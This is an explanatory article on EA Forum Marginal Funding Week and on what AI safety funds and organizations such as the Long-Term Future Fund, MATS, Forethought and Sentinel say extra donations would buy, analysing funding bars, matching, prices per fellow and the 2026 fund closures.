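# Marginal funding posts: what AI safety organizations say extra donations would buy

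## How the practice began and how Marginal Funding Week works

In a marginal funding post, an organization publicly tells prospective donors what it would do with more money than it already expects to have. The practice centers on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Forum and held a Marginal Funding Week for such posts in November of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Charities that work on animal welfare and global health write most of the posts. A smaller number come from groups working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and from funds that pay for that work.

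In these posts, organizations explain what extra donations would fund, which an ordinary appeal leaves unclear. Charities tend to advertise their best work or their average result, but a donation made today may fund neither. The best work probably has its funding already. A new gift pays for whatever the organization would add next or would otherwise cut.

### What the next dollar buys

A hypothetical research training program spends $300,000 a year on staff and an office, however many participants it has, plus $10,000 per participant. With 30 participants, it spends $600,000, an average of $20,000 each. A thirty-first participant would cost only $10,000 because the staff and office are already there. If F is the fixed cost, p the additional cost of each participant and n the number of participants, the average cost is F/n + p, while the marginal cost, the cost of one more participant, is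 p.

The extra place therefore costs half as much as the average place, but the program presumably admitted its strongest applicants first. Suppose half of the first 30 participants go on to do research, and the thirty-first has a one in four chance of doing so. The average and marginal costs per researcher are then both $40,000. The value of p can also change with the program's size, since a fortieth participant might require a second manager. And if the program has raised only $250,000, which is less than its fixed costs, the next $10,000 goes toward rent and payroll and doesn't pay for a participant.

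A similar issue came up in the comments on Tremlett's *How would your project use extra funding?* (2024), the thread in which organizations could describe their plans that year. Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that supplies shrimp producers with machines for stunning the animals before slaughter, wrote that grants covered its overheads until the end of 2026, so new money would go to the machines. Each cost $55,000, and a producer had to commit to stunning at least 120 million shrimps a year, which works out at more than 2,000 shrimps per dollar per year. Angelina Li objected that somebody has to pay the overheads, and that good practice would count them. Boddy answered that the figure on the charity's website did count them, that an extra dollar achieved more than the average one, and that the true figure was somewhere between the two. The marginal figure seems the better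 guide for a donor giving in 2024, since the overheads were funded whether or not that donor gave, though this would change if the grants ran out.

Organizations usually state their needs as a funding gap. *Marginal Funding Week (2024)* (2024), the Forum's topic page for that year, defines this as the difference between an organization's current resources and what it needs to achieve its goals. The organization chooses the goals, so a more ambitious plan produces a larger gap with the same resources. Charity evaluators have an older phrase, "room for more funding", for how much additional money an organization could put to good use. An organization can have room for more funding without having a specific funding gap. When the commenter Michael St. Jules asked how much room the Shrimp Welfare Project had, Boddy replied that it had no specific gap for 2025 but could probably use a few hundred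 thousand dollars if more producers than expected came forward.

Runway, the length of time an organization can operate on the money it holds, helps a donor judge whether a gift would pay for new work or keep the organization going. In the same thread, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, reported a runway of about five months and wrote that new funding would "mostly enable us to keep doing what we are doing". The Observatory also gave prices for articles and events, but a gift would first keep it operating.

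Other requests were harder to interpret. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a two-person team that builds software for making estimates, asked for about $200,000 for 2025 and added that the institute would be glad to expand. A commenter called Jason found this puzzling and asked for the total budget, which was about $262,000. The institute had raised $62,000 of that and had a few months of reserves. Gooen was also in talks with another donor who might help cover the gap. Jason concluded that, depending on what the other donor decided, a gift from a Forum reader might do anything from helping to keep the institute running to paying for some expansion. Readers could not have worked this out from Gooen's original post, which mentioned neither the total budget nor the other donor.

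The possible second donor matters because donations are fungible. A gift for one purpose can free other money for a different purpose, or lead another funder to give less. Suppose a donor earmarks $10,000 for the thirty-first place in the invented program. If the program would have paid for that place out of general funds, the gift in effect pays for the next item on the program's list. If a foundation had planned to fill whatever gap remained in January, the gift saves the foundation $10,000, and its effect depends on what the foundation does with that money. The Forum user abrahamrowe made the general point in the title of a November 2025 post, listed on *Funding Strategy Week 2025* (2025): the alternative use of an intervention's funding often matters more than the intervention's overall cost-effectiveness.

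### From one fund's post to a yearly week

*EA Forum plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023), a draft program for the end of that year, first proposed a themed week in which projects would describe how they would use extra donations. Its example was a post about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. In August 2023, the fund's managers had described in a post the kinds of grants it could make with different amounts of money. They later wrote that their post had probably influenced the decision to hold the week.

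Lizka Vaintrob, a CEA employee who posts as Lizka, issued the firm invitation on 2 November 2023. *Participate in the Donation Election and the first weekly theme* (Lizka, 2023) set the dates at 14 to 21 November and again linked the LTFF post as a model. Vaintrob reasoned that nobody can judge whether a donation is cost-effective without knowing what the extra money would do. The week came after one on effective giving in general and before one for debating where to donate, and a vote on a shared pot of money was to follow in December.

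The model suited grantmaking funds better than groups that run their own programs. A fund can show donors the applications it narrowly turned down, while a group that runs its own programs has to forecast what it would do with more money, and readers have much less to check that forecast against.

The Forum also opened a question thread for organizations that did not want to write a full post. In 2023, answers were supposed to include the project's name, the writer's role and how the project might use extra donations. Impact evaluations and cost-effectiveness estimates were optional. Outsiders could also post guesses about a project, provided they labeled them as guesses.

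By 2024 the prompt no longer included that invitation to outsiders, and the request for evidence had changed. Tremlett now asked for anything that would help readers understand the value of marginal donations, such as how much more productive a new assistant would make the organization and how that would affect its output. This is a better question than the one about past evaluations, because those mostly concern the average dollar. Howard and Tremlett (2025) kept the wording in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* and added a link to a guide on writing a good post. No prompt in the three years included a request for the total budget, the reserves or the names of other funders considering a grant. Jason had to ask Gooen for that information.

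### The Donation Election and its entry rule

The posts also serve as material for voters in the Donation Election, in which Forum users donate to a common fund, CEA matches the first $5,000, and users vote on who gets the money. Donors get no extra votes. To keep people from creating accounts just to vote, the Forum limits voting to users who had an account by a date in October.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
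|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Funding Week | 14–21 November | 11–17 November | 17–23 November |
| Voting | 1–15 December | 18 November–3 December | 24 November–7 December |
| Post or comment required to enter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ballot | Points divided among candidates | Ranking | Ranking |
| Winners | Three | Three | Three |

In 2023, charities did not have to write anything to become candidates. CEA listed the first candidates, and anyone could add another charity by filling in a form and raising $50 for it, as long as it was on a list kept by Giving What We Can, an organization that promotes and processes donations. Representatives of two charities that were not on the list, doebem and Vida Plena, asked around the deadline to be included. Lizka replied that CEA lacked the capacity to vet them and offered to list them on the Forum's giving page instead.

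*Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024) changed the rules to require that candidates publish a post or comment during Marginal Funding Week and be registered charities in the United States or the United Kingdom. One commenter called the second condition damaging and arbitrary. The Forum replied that grants to other kinds of organization take a lot of administrative work, and that more projects would qualify than under the old list. That defense is reasonable, but the condition means donors can't judge an organization's merit by its absence from the ballot. By 2025 the rules also explicitly admitted projects with a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on a project's behalf.

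The first condition matters more to readers of the posts. In 2023, 19 organizations wrote full posts and 23 left shorter comments. In 2024 there were 46 posts and 25 comments, and the Forum's organizers attributed the rise mainly to the new rule. Donors had more posts to compare, but organizations now had a reason to write even if they had no urgent use for money, and they were addressing voters as well as donors. The incentive to oversell is small, since the three awards listed in *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025) add up to about $15,000. Some participants also said openly that they didn't need money. For example, the 2024 topic page includes a post from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects, announcing that it was not currently short of funding.

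The voting method changed too. In 2023 voters divided points among the candidates in the proportions they thought the money should be split. Tremlett and Howard (2024), in *Donation Election*, replaced the points with a ranking. The count begins with everyone's first choice. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of those ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until three candidates remain, and they share the pot in proportion to their final votes, so counts of 150, 100 and 50 would give them a half, a third and a sixth. Once 100 people have voted, the Forum's front page shows a running total. Voters may change their ballots in response and may rank tactically, but they may not vote from two accounts, and the Forum can cancel votes where a group has mobilized a bloc for its own organization. The exact closing time is secret, to discourage people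 from waiting until the last minute.

CEA had announced the limit of three winners and begun taking donations before noticing that the limit was inconvenient. It kept the limit partly because it did not want donors to feel misled by a change, as the organizers explained in *Vote in the Donation Election by 15 December*. Paying every candidate its share would also have meant sending some of them tiny sums at a relatively high cost.

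In the comments on Tremlett's *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025), Jonathan B argued that the election's ranked voting method can eliminate a candidate most voters would prefer to the eventual winners, because it counts only first choices in each round. Jonathan B recounted the published 2024 ballots by comparing the candidates in pairs and found the same three winners in a different order. This suggests the flaw did little harm in 2024, though it could change the winners in a closer election. Jason replied that the election exists more to provoke discussion and record the community's preferences than to distribute the money, which would make the flaw tolerable.

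### The 2025 edition

For 2025, Tremlett announced a dedicated page that would collect the marginal funding posts. The team hoped to advertise it to interested donors who do not normally read the Forum. The Forum still encouraged organizations to post if they could not legally receive money from the election.

The candidates came from Tremlett's own invitations and from an open call to charities. The organizers said in the comments on *Donation Election 2025* (2025) that users could not suggest organizations. In 2023, a supporter with $50 could put a listed charity on the ballot even if the charity had written nothing, but by 2025 a charity had to write something during the week to appear.

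Voters could read summaries instead of the posts. In *Meet the Candidates*, Tremlett and Valerie (2025) summarized the candidates in a table, co-written with the AI model GPT-5, that included a column for the use of marginal funding. They promised to pay $10 into the fund for each person who spotted an error. *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election 2024* (2024) used summaries from ChatGPT and warned readers to treat them with caution. A donor who wants to know the conditions attached to a price or a plan still has to read the original post, and preferably the comments.

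Searches turned up no announcement of a Marginal Funding Week for November 2026.

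## What funds reveal by describing applications near the cutoff

In the summer of 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund wanted $5 million for the next six months but had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises. Applications had grown in number and quality. In the year to March 2023 the fund had received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600 each. Two of its managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, wrote *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) to show donors which projects the fund would add if it raised more. The post later became the model for the Forum's themed week.

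### Turning scores into budgets

Each application went to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved an application if its average score exceeded the funding bar, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 and had reached 2.9 by August 2023.

Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score and added up their costs from the top. The running total shows how much money each possible bar, or minimum score, would require. If application i has score sᵢ and cost cᵢ, a bar of t requires C(t), the sum of cᵢ over all applications with sᵢ ≥ t. A fund with budget B can lower its bar as long as C(t) stays within B. Suppose four applications cost $50,000 each and score 4.0, 3.2, 2.7 and 2.1. A fund with $100,000 can pay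 for the first two. Another $50,000 would pay for the marginal grant, the application that scored 2.7.

Parikh then divided the real list into tiers by cumulative cost. The two managers drew applications at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional grants.

| Raised over six months | Funding bar | One of the fictional grants the fund would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not stated | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year investigating how advanced models fail |
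| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's work on a new approach to interpretability, the study of how models work inside |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate the "Most Important Century" blog series into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at organizations concerned with the long-term future |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers did not find especially impactful |

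In Zhang and Parikh's example, if the fund raised $1.2 million, it would pay for everything in the first two tiers and spend the remaining $200,000 on the best few projects in the $5 million tier. That tier held roughly $4 million of applications, and the samples came from anywhere in it. A donor who gave when the fund had $1.2 million was therefore probably buying something better than the typical sample, and one who gave when it had $4.9 million was probably buying something worse.

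Zhang also described a common borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a research project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers don't. The median application of this kind fell slightly below a bar of 2.5 and just above a bar of 2.0. This description may be more useful to donors than the samples because it connects a score to a recognizable type of applicant.

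The cost of maintaining a given bar also changes over time. The fund used a bar of 2.0 until November 2022 and had never spent $7.5 million in six months under it, because too few applications were good enough. By August 2023, keeping that bar would have cost $7.5 million over six months.

Some of the next donations probably went to applications that had already cleared the bar. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) told readers of its April 2023 grant recommendations that it had responded to the shortage by putting on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar. One applicant wrote in the comments that they had applied in April and emailed twice since without a reply.

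### How the match changed the comparison

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had supplied about 40% of the fund's money. In 2023 it stopped making direct grants to the fund and began adding $2 to every $1 from other donors. Zhang and Parikh advised readers to give elsewhere if they knew of an organization whose marginal work was better by a factor of "between 1x and 3x", with the exact factor depending on the reader's view of Open Philanthropy's other spending.

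The range depends on how much good the matching money would otherwise have done. Let L be the good a dollar does at the LTFF and P the good it does when Open Philanthropy spends it elsewhere. A donated dollar puts three dollars into the fund and takes two away from Open Philanthropy's other uses, so it achieves 3L − 2P. If P is zero, a rival charity has to do more than three times as much good per dollar as the LTFF to be the better choice. If P equals L, the match makes no difference. For a donor who thought Open Philanthropy spent its money better than the LTFF did, the match was a reason not to give.

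The match also applied only to the first $1.75 million in donations, and donors had given about $1.28 million of that by mid-November 2023. If other donors were going to give the rest anyway, one more gift would bring in no extra money from Open Philanthropy.

### From tiers to near-misses

By that November, donations had picked up and the managers had a better idea of how much they could spend each month. They dropped the tiers and listed ten fictional applications, each based on one to three real ones, to represent the most promising applications they had recently turned down. The requests ranged from $7,000 to $130,000. In one, a software engineer with seven years' experience asked for $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. Another was for $10,000, mostly to hire an immigration lawyer, so that a British think-tank fellow in Washington could qualify for government jobs.

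Parikh invited readers to give more to the fund if these projects looked better than their next best option, and less if they looked worse. He acknowledged that the managers did not have a good sense of what projects the more established organizations were leaving out for lack of money, so donors had little to compare with the fund's detailed descriptions of its near-misses.

A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more cases, costing between $6,000 and $175,000. They included a $25,000 stipend for a lawyer to finish a book on AI governance and $50,000 for a group building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. This time the list mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections and did not label them, and a commenter asked which of the nine had passed. The missing labels matter little to a donor if quality changes gradually around the cutoff, because the next grant will then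 resemble the last one funded, but they make the list much less informative for an applicant trying to guess where the cutoff was.

Neither list included a budget or a numerical bar. Someone giving $20,000 would not need them, because a gift of that size would hardly move the bar. But the ten near-misses of 2023 would have cost $467,000 in total, so a $1 million donation would have funded all of them and other projects further down the ranking. Only the August method could have shown those lower-ranked projects.

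### How far the samples can be trusted

Zhang and Parikh warned that the scores were precise only near the cutoff. The managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would pass, so they put little effort into deciding whether a clear rejection deserved a 1.0 or a 1.5. This makes the $7.5 million and $10 million tiers the least reliable part of the August post. The later lists are more reliable because they stayed close to the cutoff.

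The managers didn't all use the scale in the same way either. In principle, zero meant a grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. One manager wrote in the comments that they would usually still give a low positive score to a grant that seemed mildly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it if others felt strongly. The average of these scores can be used to decide who gets funded, but it doesn't measure how much good each grant would do, so a project with a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one with a score of 2.

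The LTFF's managers wrote that they judged applications by their own "subjective worldviews", and they published no scoring rubric with these posts. A reader of the samples can see roughly what passed but has to guess why. Many public grant programs publish a rubric with a fixed number of points for each criterion, which lets an outsider see why one application beat another.

The August samples also said little about the applicants, although the managers considered an applicant's quality and fit with the project very important. The later lists included more about them, such as publications, previous grants, and the growth of a group's membership. But an entry could combine up to three applications, so the person and the project it described may have come from different ones. A donor can use these descriptions to judge what kind of work the fund was turning down, but is much less able to judge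 whether a particular rejection was a mistake.

A commenter on the August post noted that donors care about what each dollar buys, but drawing applications at random gives a $2,000 grant the same chance of selection as a $169,000 one (the fund's 5th and 95th percentiles). If a tier had nine grants of $10,000 and one of $110,000, the large grant would take 55% of the money, but a single random draw would have a 90% chance of missing it. With only three to five samples per tier, the error could be considerable. The commenter proposed making the chance of selection proportional to a grant's size, and Zhang agreed that this was a good point.

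Parikh worried that publishing near-misses would discourage promising people from applying, but decided that transparency was worth the risk. The worry had some basis, since one commenter had moved toward the view that "it's a bad idea to fund me" after the August post. Another reader suggested including some grants from just above the bar in the November list. Someone who appeared to be a fund manager replied that those grants looked much the same and that quality didn't drop sharply around the bar, though it had in the past. This was also reassuring for donors, because it meant that a marginal grant was nearly as good as the weakest grant the fund was already making.

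Nuño Sempere raised a broader objection in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), written some years before its publication. Sempere wanted a fixed standard against which the charity evaluator SoGive could compare projects, and rejected the LTFF's margin because the value of the fund's next grant fell fairly steeply as its budget grew, so the standard would keep moving. The managers also spent only about an hour on each grant, and Sempere thought an evaluator with more time should be able to find better ones. The moving standard is a problem for an evaluator, but hardly for a donor choosing where to give this month. The short reviews matter to both, since a near-miss is only as informative as the managers' judgment of it.

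### The argument for the fund as a whole

In late 2024 Zhang made a different kind of appeal in the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*. Zhang argued that somebody has to fund early-stage safety researchers outside the big AI companies, help people change careers, and back unusual projects quickly, and that hardly anyone else was doing all of this. Many large funders did not make grants below several hundred thousand dollars. Zhang estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work, which might support five to ten people in training and two to five independent researchers.

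Zhang said that this was not a complete argument for donating and referred readers to the near-miss lists. The argument concerns whether the fund should exist at a certain size. If the fund was about to fall below that size, a gift might help save all these functions at once. If it was safely above, the gift would fund another near-miss application, and its value would depend little on the importance of the functions.

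Neel Nanda, who described the LTFF as a default choice for donations, asked in the comments how its grants for early careers and career changes compared with Open Philanthropy's. He suggested that the LTFF leave most of that work to Open Philanthropy and focus on what Open Philanthropy would not fund or what the LTFF did better. When asked for examples, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, guessed at several, including campaigns to pause AI development, a right-leaning AI think tank and research on digital sentience. If he was right, donors who cared about such projects had a much better reason to use the fund than donors who wanted to support career changes.

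Jason, the commenter who had pressed Ozzie Gooen for a total budget, suggested separate sub-funds so that donors could choose among the functions. Zhang was open to the idea but pointed out that the managers could offset any earmarks with their unrestricted money. Earmarks for a function would make a difference only if they exceeded what the fund would have spent on it anyway.

### A fund with money to spare

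The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) and the LTFF are both part of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds housed at CEA. In October 2023, when EAIF was also short of money, it too described applications near its cutoff, in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* A year later, *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) reported $3.3 million in hand, against expected grants of $1.4 million for 2024 and $2.5 million for 2025. More donations would not change EAIF's immediate decisions, and the LTFF needed money more.

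The fund was still rejecting applicants, and a commenter found it odd that a group such as EA Poland lacked money while the fund for such groups did not. hbesceli (2024), who wrote the statement, replied that most of the rejected projects would do some good, but less than the money could do in other fields. The bar was higher than in previous years even though the fund had money to spare. The managers were unsure where to set it and thought they might lower it later.

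This limits what donors can learn from near-misses. The LTFF's method depends on the assumption that more money lowers the bar. That was fair for the LTFF, whose managers generally did not save from one year to the next and planned to respond to a windfall by seeking more applications and lowering the bar. At the Infrastructure Fund in late 2024, an extra dollar would have gone into reserves, so a list of narrow rejections would have shown donors projects that their money was not going to fund.

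The fund's position changed again within six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained* (2025) reported in May that money was tighter, although the managers had raised the bar only slightly. By November the fund expected to finish the year with $2.8 million in grants made and $0.9 million left, so it needed another $1.9 million to match that grantmaking in 2026, according to its *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (2025). The managers expected to divide money among project areas in roughly the same way at any level of funding, so a donor can tell what kind of project a gift would support but not how good the next one would be.

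### The closures of 2026

In August 2026, Parikh announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Parikh explained that other grantmakers had started working in the fund's area since 2017, that its managers had other work they valued more, and that some of the grants Parikh liked best created legal difficulties for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers did not expect to lower their bar much to spend the remaining money.

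Most of the $2.8 million was due to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started, with plans to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same project split the cost. This makes near-misses harder to interpret, because a project that one funder narrowly rejects may get its money from another, and a gift to one funder may partly reduce what the others pay.

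Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, is closing its public fund as well. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) gave 30 September as the cutoff for donations, and Longview promised a final grant report later in the year. The fund had distributed more than $3.5 million since 2022 to groups working on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview decided that a public fund took sustained attention it would rather give to its advisory work. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) confirmed that this fund and the LTFF planned a last round of grants in late 2026.

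The LTFF's near-misses are now a poor guide for anyone considering the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh argued that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, which was why the new team took a new name. An LTFF score of 2.5 has no established meaning under that team. Giving What We Can declined to carry over its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund, which it plans to assess in early 2027.

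EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new fund, starting before the end of 2026, with write-ups of representative grants and the reasons for making them. It has not mentioned rejected applications. Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, believes it could usefully spend several times its seed grant of about $1 million. Write-ups of successful applications will help donors judge Lundin's taste, but donors would need to see what the fund turned down for lack of money to check whether it could use that much more.

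## What organizations say about their own prices and plans

Groups that run their own programs have to give donors a forecast of what extra money would buy. Some AI safety groups quote a price for one more unit of their work, and others publish a smaller and a larger budget. One has estimated how much it reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) per million dollars.

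### The price of one more fellow

MATS, a Berkeley program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has quoted a price per additional scholar every year. In 2023 it asked for $21,000. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, gave the figure as $35,000 in Tremlett's 2024 thread and $40,800 in the 2025 thread by Howard and Tremlett. The price nearly doubled in two years, but it's hard to tell whether the figures cover the same things.

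The 2023 figure was for a ten-week winter program. The 2024 figure was for the following summer, and Kidd didn't say how long that program or the ones planned for 2026 would be. At the 2023 rate of $2,100 a week, $35,000 would pay for almost 17 weeks and $40,800 for more than 19, so the weekly cost went up unless the program had become much longer. Scholars received nearly the same things in the first two years. Both descriptions included housing, office space, seminars and mentorship, though "research coaching" had become "research management". Kidd didn't say whether the price covered an optional extension in London for the best scholars. A donor can use $40,800 as the 2025 price of a place, but can't conclude from the three figures that MATS had become less efficient.

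The role of other funders had changed too. In 2023 MATS could pay for about 50 scholars and wanted 10 to 15 more, at a cost of $210,000 to $315,000. A year later Kidd reported that donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects directly, had paid for about 11 extra scholars. By 2025 MATS was taking 100 fellows twice a year and was, in Kidd's words, "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". Kidd wanted to expand the next summer and winter programs to 120 fellows each, add a fall program, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. The 40 extra summer and winter places alone would cost about $1.6 million. A donor offering to fund one would want to know whether Coefficient would pay for it anyway.

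Kidd also reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organizations or teams. These are averages over everyone MATS admitted, and some of those people would have entered the field without it. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere suggested comparing the fellows a program barely accepted with the applicants it barely turned down. If the two groups did equally well afterwards, the program made little difference to people near its cutoff, who are the ones an extra donation would pay for. Kidd offered no such comparison.

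### Price lists

Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and a research fellowship, gave donors a more itemized list of prices. In 2024 Esben Kran said that a hackathon participant cost as little as $30 and that a fellow cost about $3,000 on average in direct costs. Apart could send a second member of each team to conferences for $20,000. It could extend a research project for $15,000 to $30,000, for example by moving its cybersecurity tests onto Inspect, a platform for the UK AI safety institute's evaluations.

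In Tremlett and Valerie's summary of the 2025 list, a hackathon for more than 300 people was priced at $12,500, or roughly $42 each, and a fellow at $5,000. The $5,000 supported the fellow through to a conference paper, and the fellow also received over $5,000 of computing from partners, so the price isn't directly comparable with the previous year's $3,000.

The $5,000 price covers only the direct cost of a fellow, so it is too low once the existing staff have no time to spare. One of the larger items on Apart's 2025 list was $90,000 for a project manager who would let it take on more fellows. If one manager could look after 30 fellows a year (an invented number), that would add $3,000 to the cost of each. Kran hadn't ranked the items on the 2024 menu either, so a donor who didn't earmark the money couldn't tell which item it would fund.

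Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated that $35,000 would produce about two leading media pieces and ten supporting ones, though he said the group couldn't cleanly separate its media work from its other work. An event cost around $20,000 and a policy paper around $18,000. The Observatory also tried to measure its effect on readers. In its surveys, between 34% and 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of its articles, and about half of that effect lasted.

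Each of those percentages came from only 50 people, so the margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way, and an article that scored 50% wasn't clearly better than one that scored 34%. Barten also gave no readership figures, which is a bigger problem. If the twelve pieces reached 100,000 readers who responded like the survey sample, $35,000 would have a lasting effect on 17,000 to 25,000 of them, at $1.40 to $2.06 each. With 10,000 readers, the cost per person affected would be ten times as high.

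### Budgets instead of prices

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, asked for money to carry out a plan and didn't give a price per unit of research. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it already had enough money to run at its baseline size until mid-December 2026. Another $2.4 million would keep it at that size until June 2027, and $3.9 million would also let it expand.

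The 2026 budget was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff in the baseline case and $5.1 million for about 16 in the expanded one. The two requests differ by $1.5 million, of which roughly $1 million is for 2026 and the rest for the first half of 2027. The extra spending is about $324,000 per additional staff member per year, close to the baseline average of $317,000, although part of it would go to fellowships and events.

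It's less clear what a gift of $100,000 would have done. If Forethought put the baseline first, the gift would have paid for little more than a week of work in 2027. But Forethought was in the middle of a hiring round and thought it might find more good candidates than it could afford, so the gift might instead have helped it make another offer within months. Its appeal suggested that hiring was the more likely use. With a year of money in hand, Forethought could choose between a longer runway and a larger team, and it gave no rule for dividing the money between them.

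Advocacy is even harder to price. PauseAI US (2024), which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, held a question session on the Forum when it had money only until the end of that year. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wanted $150,000 to keep it going until the middle of 2025. The annual budget was just under $300,000, including $260,000 for salaries. The few paid staff and their volunteers planned to organize a protest every quarter, hand out flyers every month and lobby Congress. Felix De Simone, who did the lobbying, had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and planned to speak to more than 50 others over the next six months. Dividing $150,000 by 50 gives $3,000 per office, but that figure includes the cost of the protests and doesn't show whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind.

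One reader announced a $90,000 gift in the comments, which was 60% of the $150,000 target. That left a gap of $60,000 or less, but the post still listed the full target.

### Risk averted per million dollars

Sentinel is a small team that watches news and social media for early signs of a global catastrophe. Its leaders, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, estimated in *Sentinel* (2025) that a full budget of about $1.6 million would let the team reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a reduction of 3.5 would lower a 10% risk to 9.965%. They estimated the reduction per million dollars at 0.27 to 7.2 basis points.

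At these rates, a basis point costs between $140,000 and $3.7 million. Sur and Sempere compared their estimate with a threshold of $20 million, which they got by supposing that $20 billion was available to prevent a 10% risk, or $20 million for each of 1,000 basis points. Even the highest cost in Sentinel's range is less than a fifth of this threshold. A donor who accepts the range can therefore decide that Sentinel is worth funding without a narrower estimate. The width of the range matters when choosing between Sentinel and something else that also beats the threshold.

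The range itself is open to doubt. At the optimistic end, $140 million would remove the entire 10% risk if returns stayed constant. They wouldn't, but the figure still implies that either Sentinel is extremely cost-effective or the top of the range is too high. Sur and Sempere acknowledged that an estimate of their own work might be too optimistic, and invited readers to change the numbers in their model.

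Sempere's older estimate for technical safety research of the kind MATS supports was even wider, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Much of the spread came from uncertainty about how much the AI safety community reduces risk in total, which Sempere put at 0.01% to 2%. SoGive, which had commissioned the work, suspected that all four main inputs could be inaccurate. The two ranges overlap between $1.8 million and $3.7 million. Most of Sentinel's range is lower, but Sempere worked on both estimates and helps run Sentinel, so the comparison is a weak basis for ranking the two.

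The estimate also covers the whole budget, and Sentinel had already raised $700,000. Emergency response was the only area with no funding yet. Sur and Sempere wanted $130,000 for an alert system, $150,000 a year for someone to lead the work, $100,000 in cash they could spend within a day, and $45,000 for three drills. They believed much of Sentinel's impact depended on somebody acting on its warnings. That would make these items worth more than the average dollar, but they gave no separate estimate for them. Donors could fund a single project, and the itemized costs are probably more useful for choosing one than the basis points.

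### When the quoted price applies

PIBBSS looks for lessons for AI safety in the parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Dušan Nešić wrote in the 2024 thread that an additional fellow cost about $20,000 for three months, but that PIBBSS first had to find the money for its fixed costs. It had about six months of runway. Nešić was fairly optimistic, and added that PIBBSS could use $3 million or more over the next 18 months.

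The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) had the same problem but no unit price. It still had to raise most of its $262,000 budget for 2025, about $200,000 of which was for its two engineers, including taxes and health care. Ozzie Gooen said that QURI could use one or two more people if it had more than the baseline funding. The table shows what $60,000 would have bought at each organization.

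| Recipient of $60,000 | If others cover the core budget | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | Three more fellows for three months | A share of fixed costs and no extra fellows |
| QURI | About seven months of a third engineer | Less than three months of the existing team |

A donor could adjust the price for this risk. If there is a 70% chance that PIBBSS finds its fixed costs elsewhere, the $60,000 buys 2.1 extra fellows on average, at about $28,600 each. In the other 30% of cases, the gift might be worth far more than three fellows if it keeps PIBBSS open, or very little if it only delays closure by a few weeks. A pledge that PIBBSS collects only if it raises a minimum total reduces the risk of paying for such a delay.

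Gooen admitted being unsure what message to send in this position. Giving Green, a climate charity that posted in the same thread, handled this well. It said all new money would go to its existing staff until it had closed a $500,000 gap. If a large funder renewed its grant and the rest of the gap closed, the next $10,000 would buy office tools, $50,000 would pay for a communications firm, and $200,000 would pay for a new employee for about two years. PauseAI, a separate organization from PauseAI US, later posted an appeal when it had money only until October. A reader had to ask what would happen to its current projects if its funding gap stayed open.

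### Why nobody else has paid

When a well-known project is still asking the public for money, informed funders may already have said no. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes such cases, mostly from the LTFF. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighboring field recognized as commonplace. Other applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier grant, or were rejected over credible evidence of something worse, such as faked data. The LTFF often couldn't publish its reasons. Some private donors told one of its managers that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would, but in several cases it had already turned the project down.

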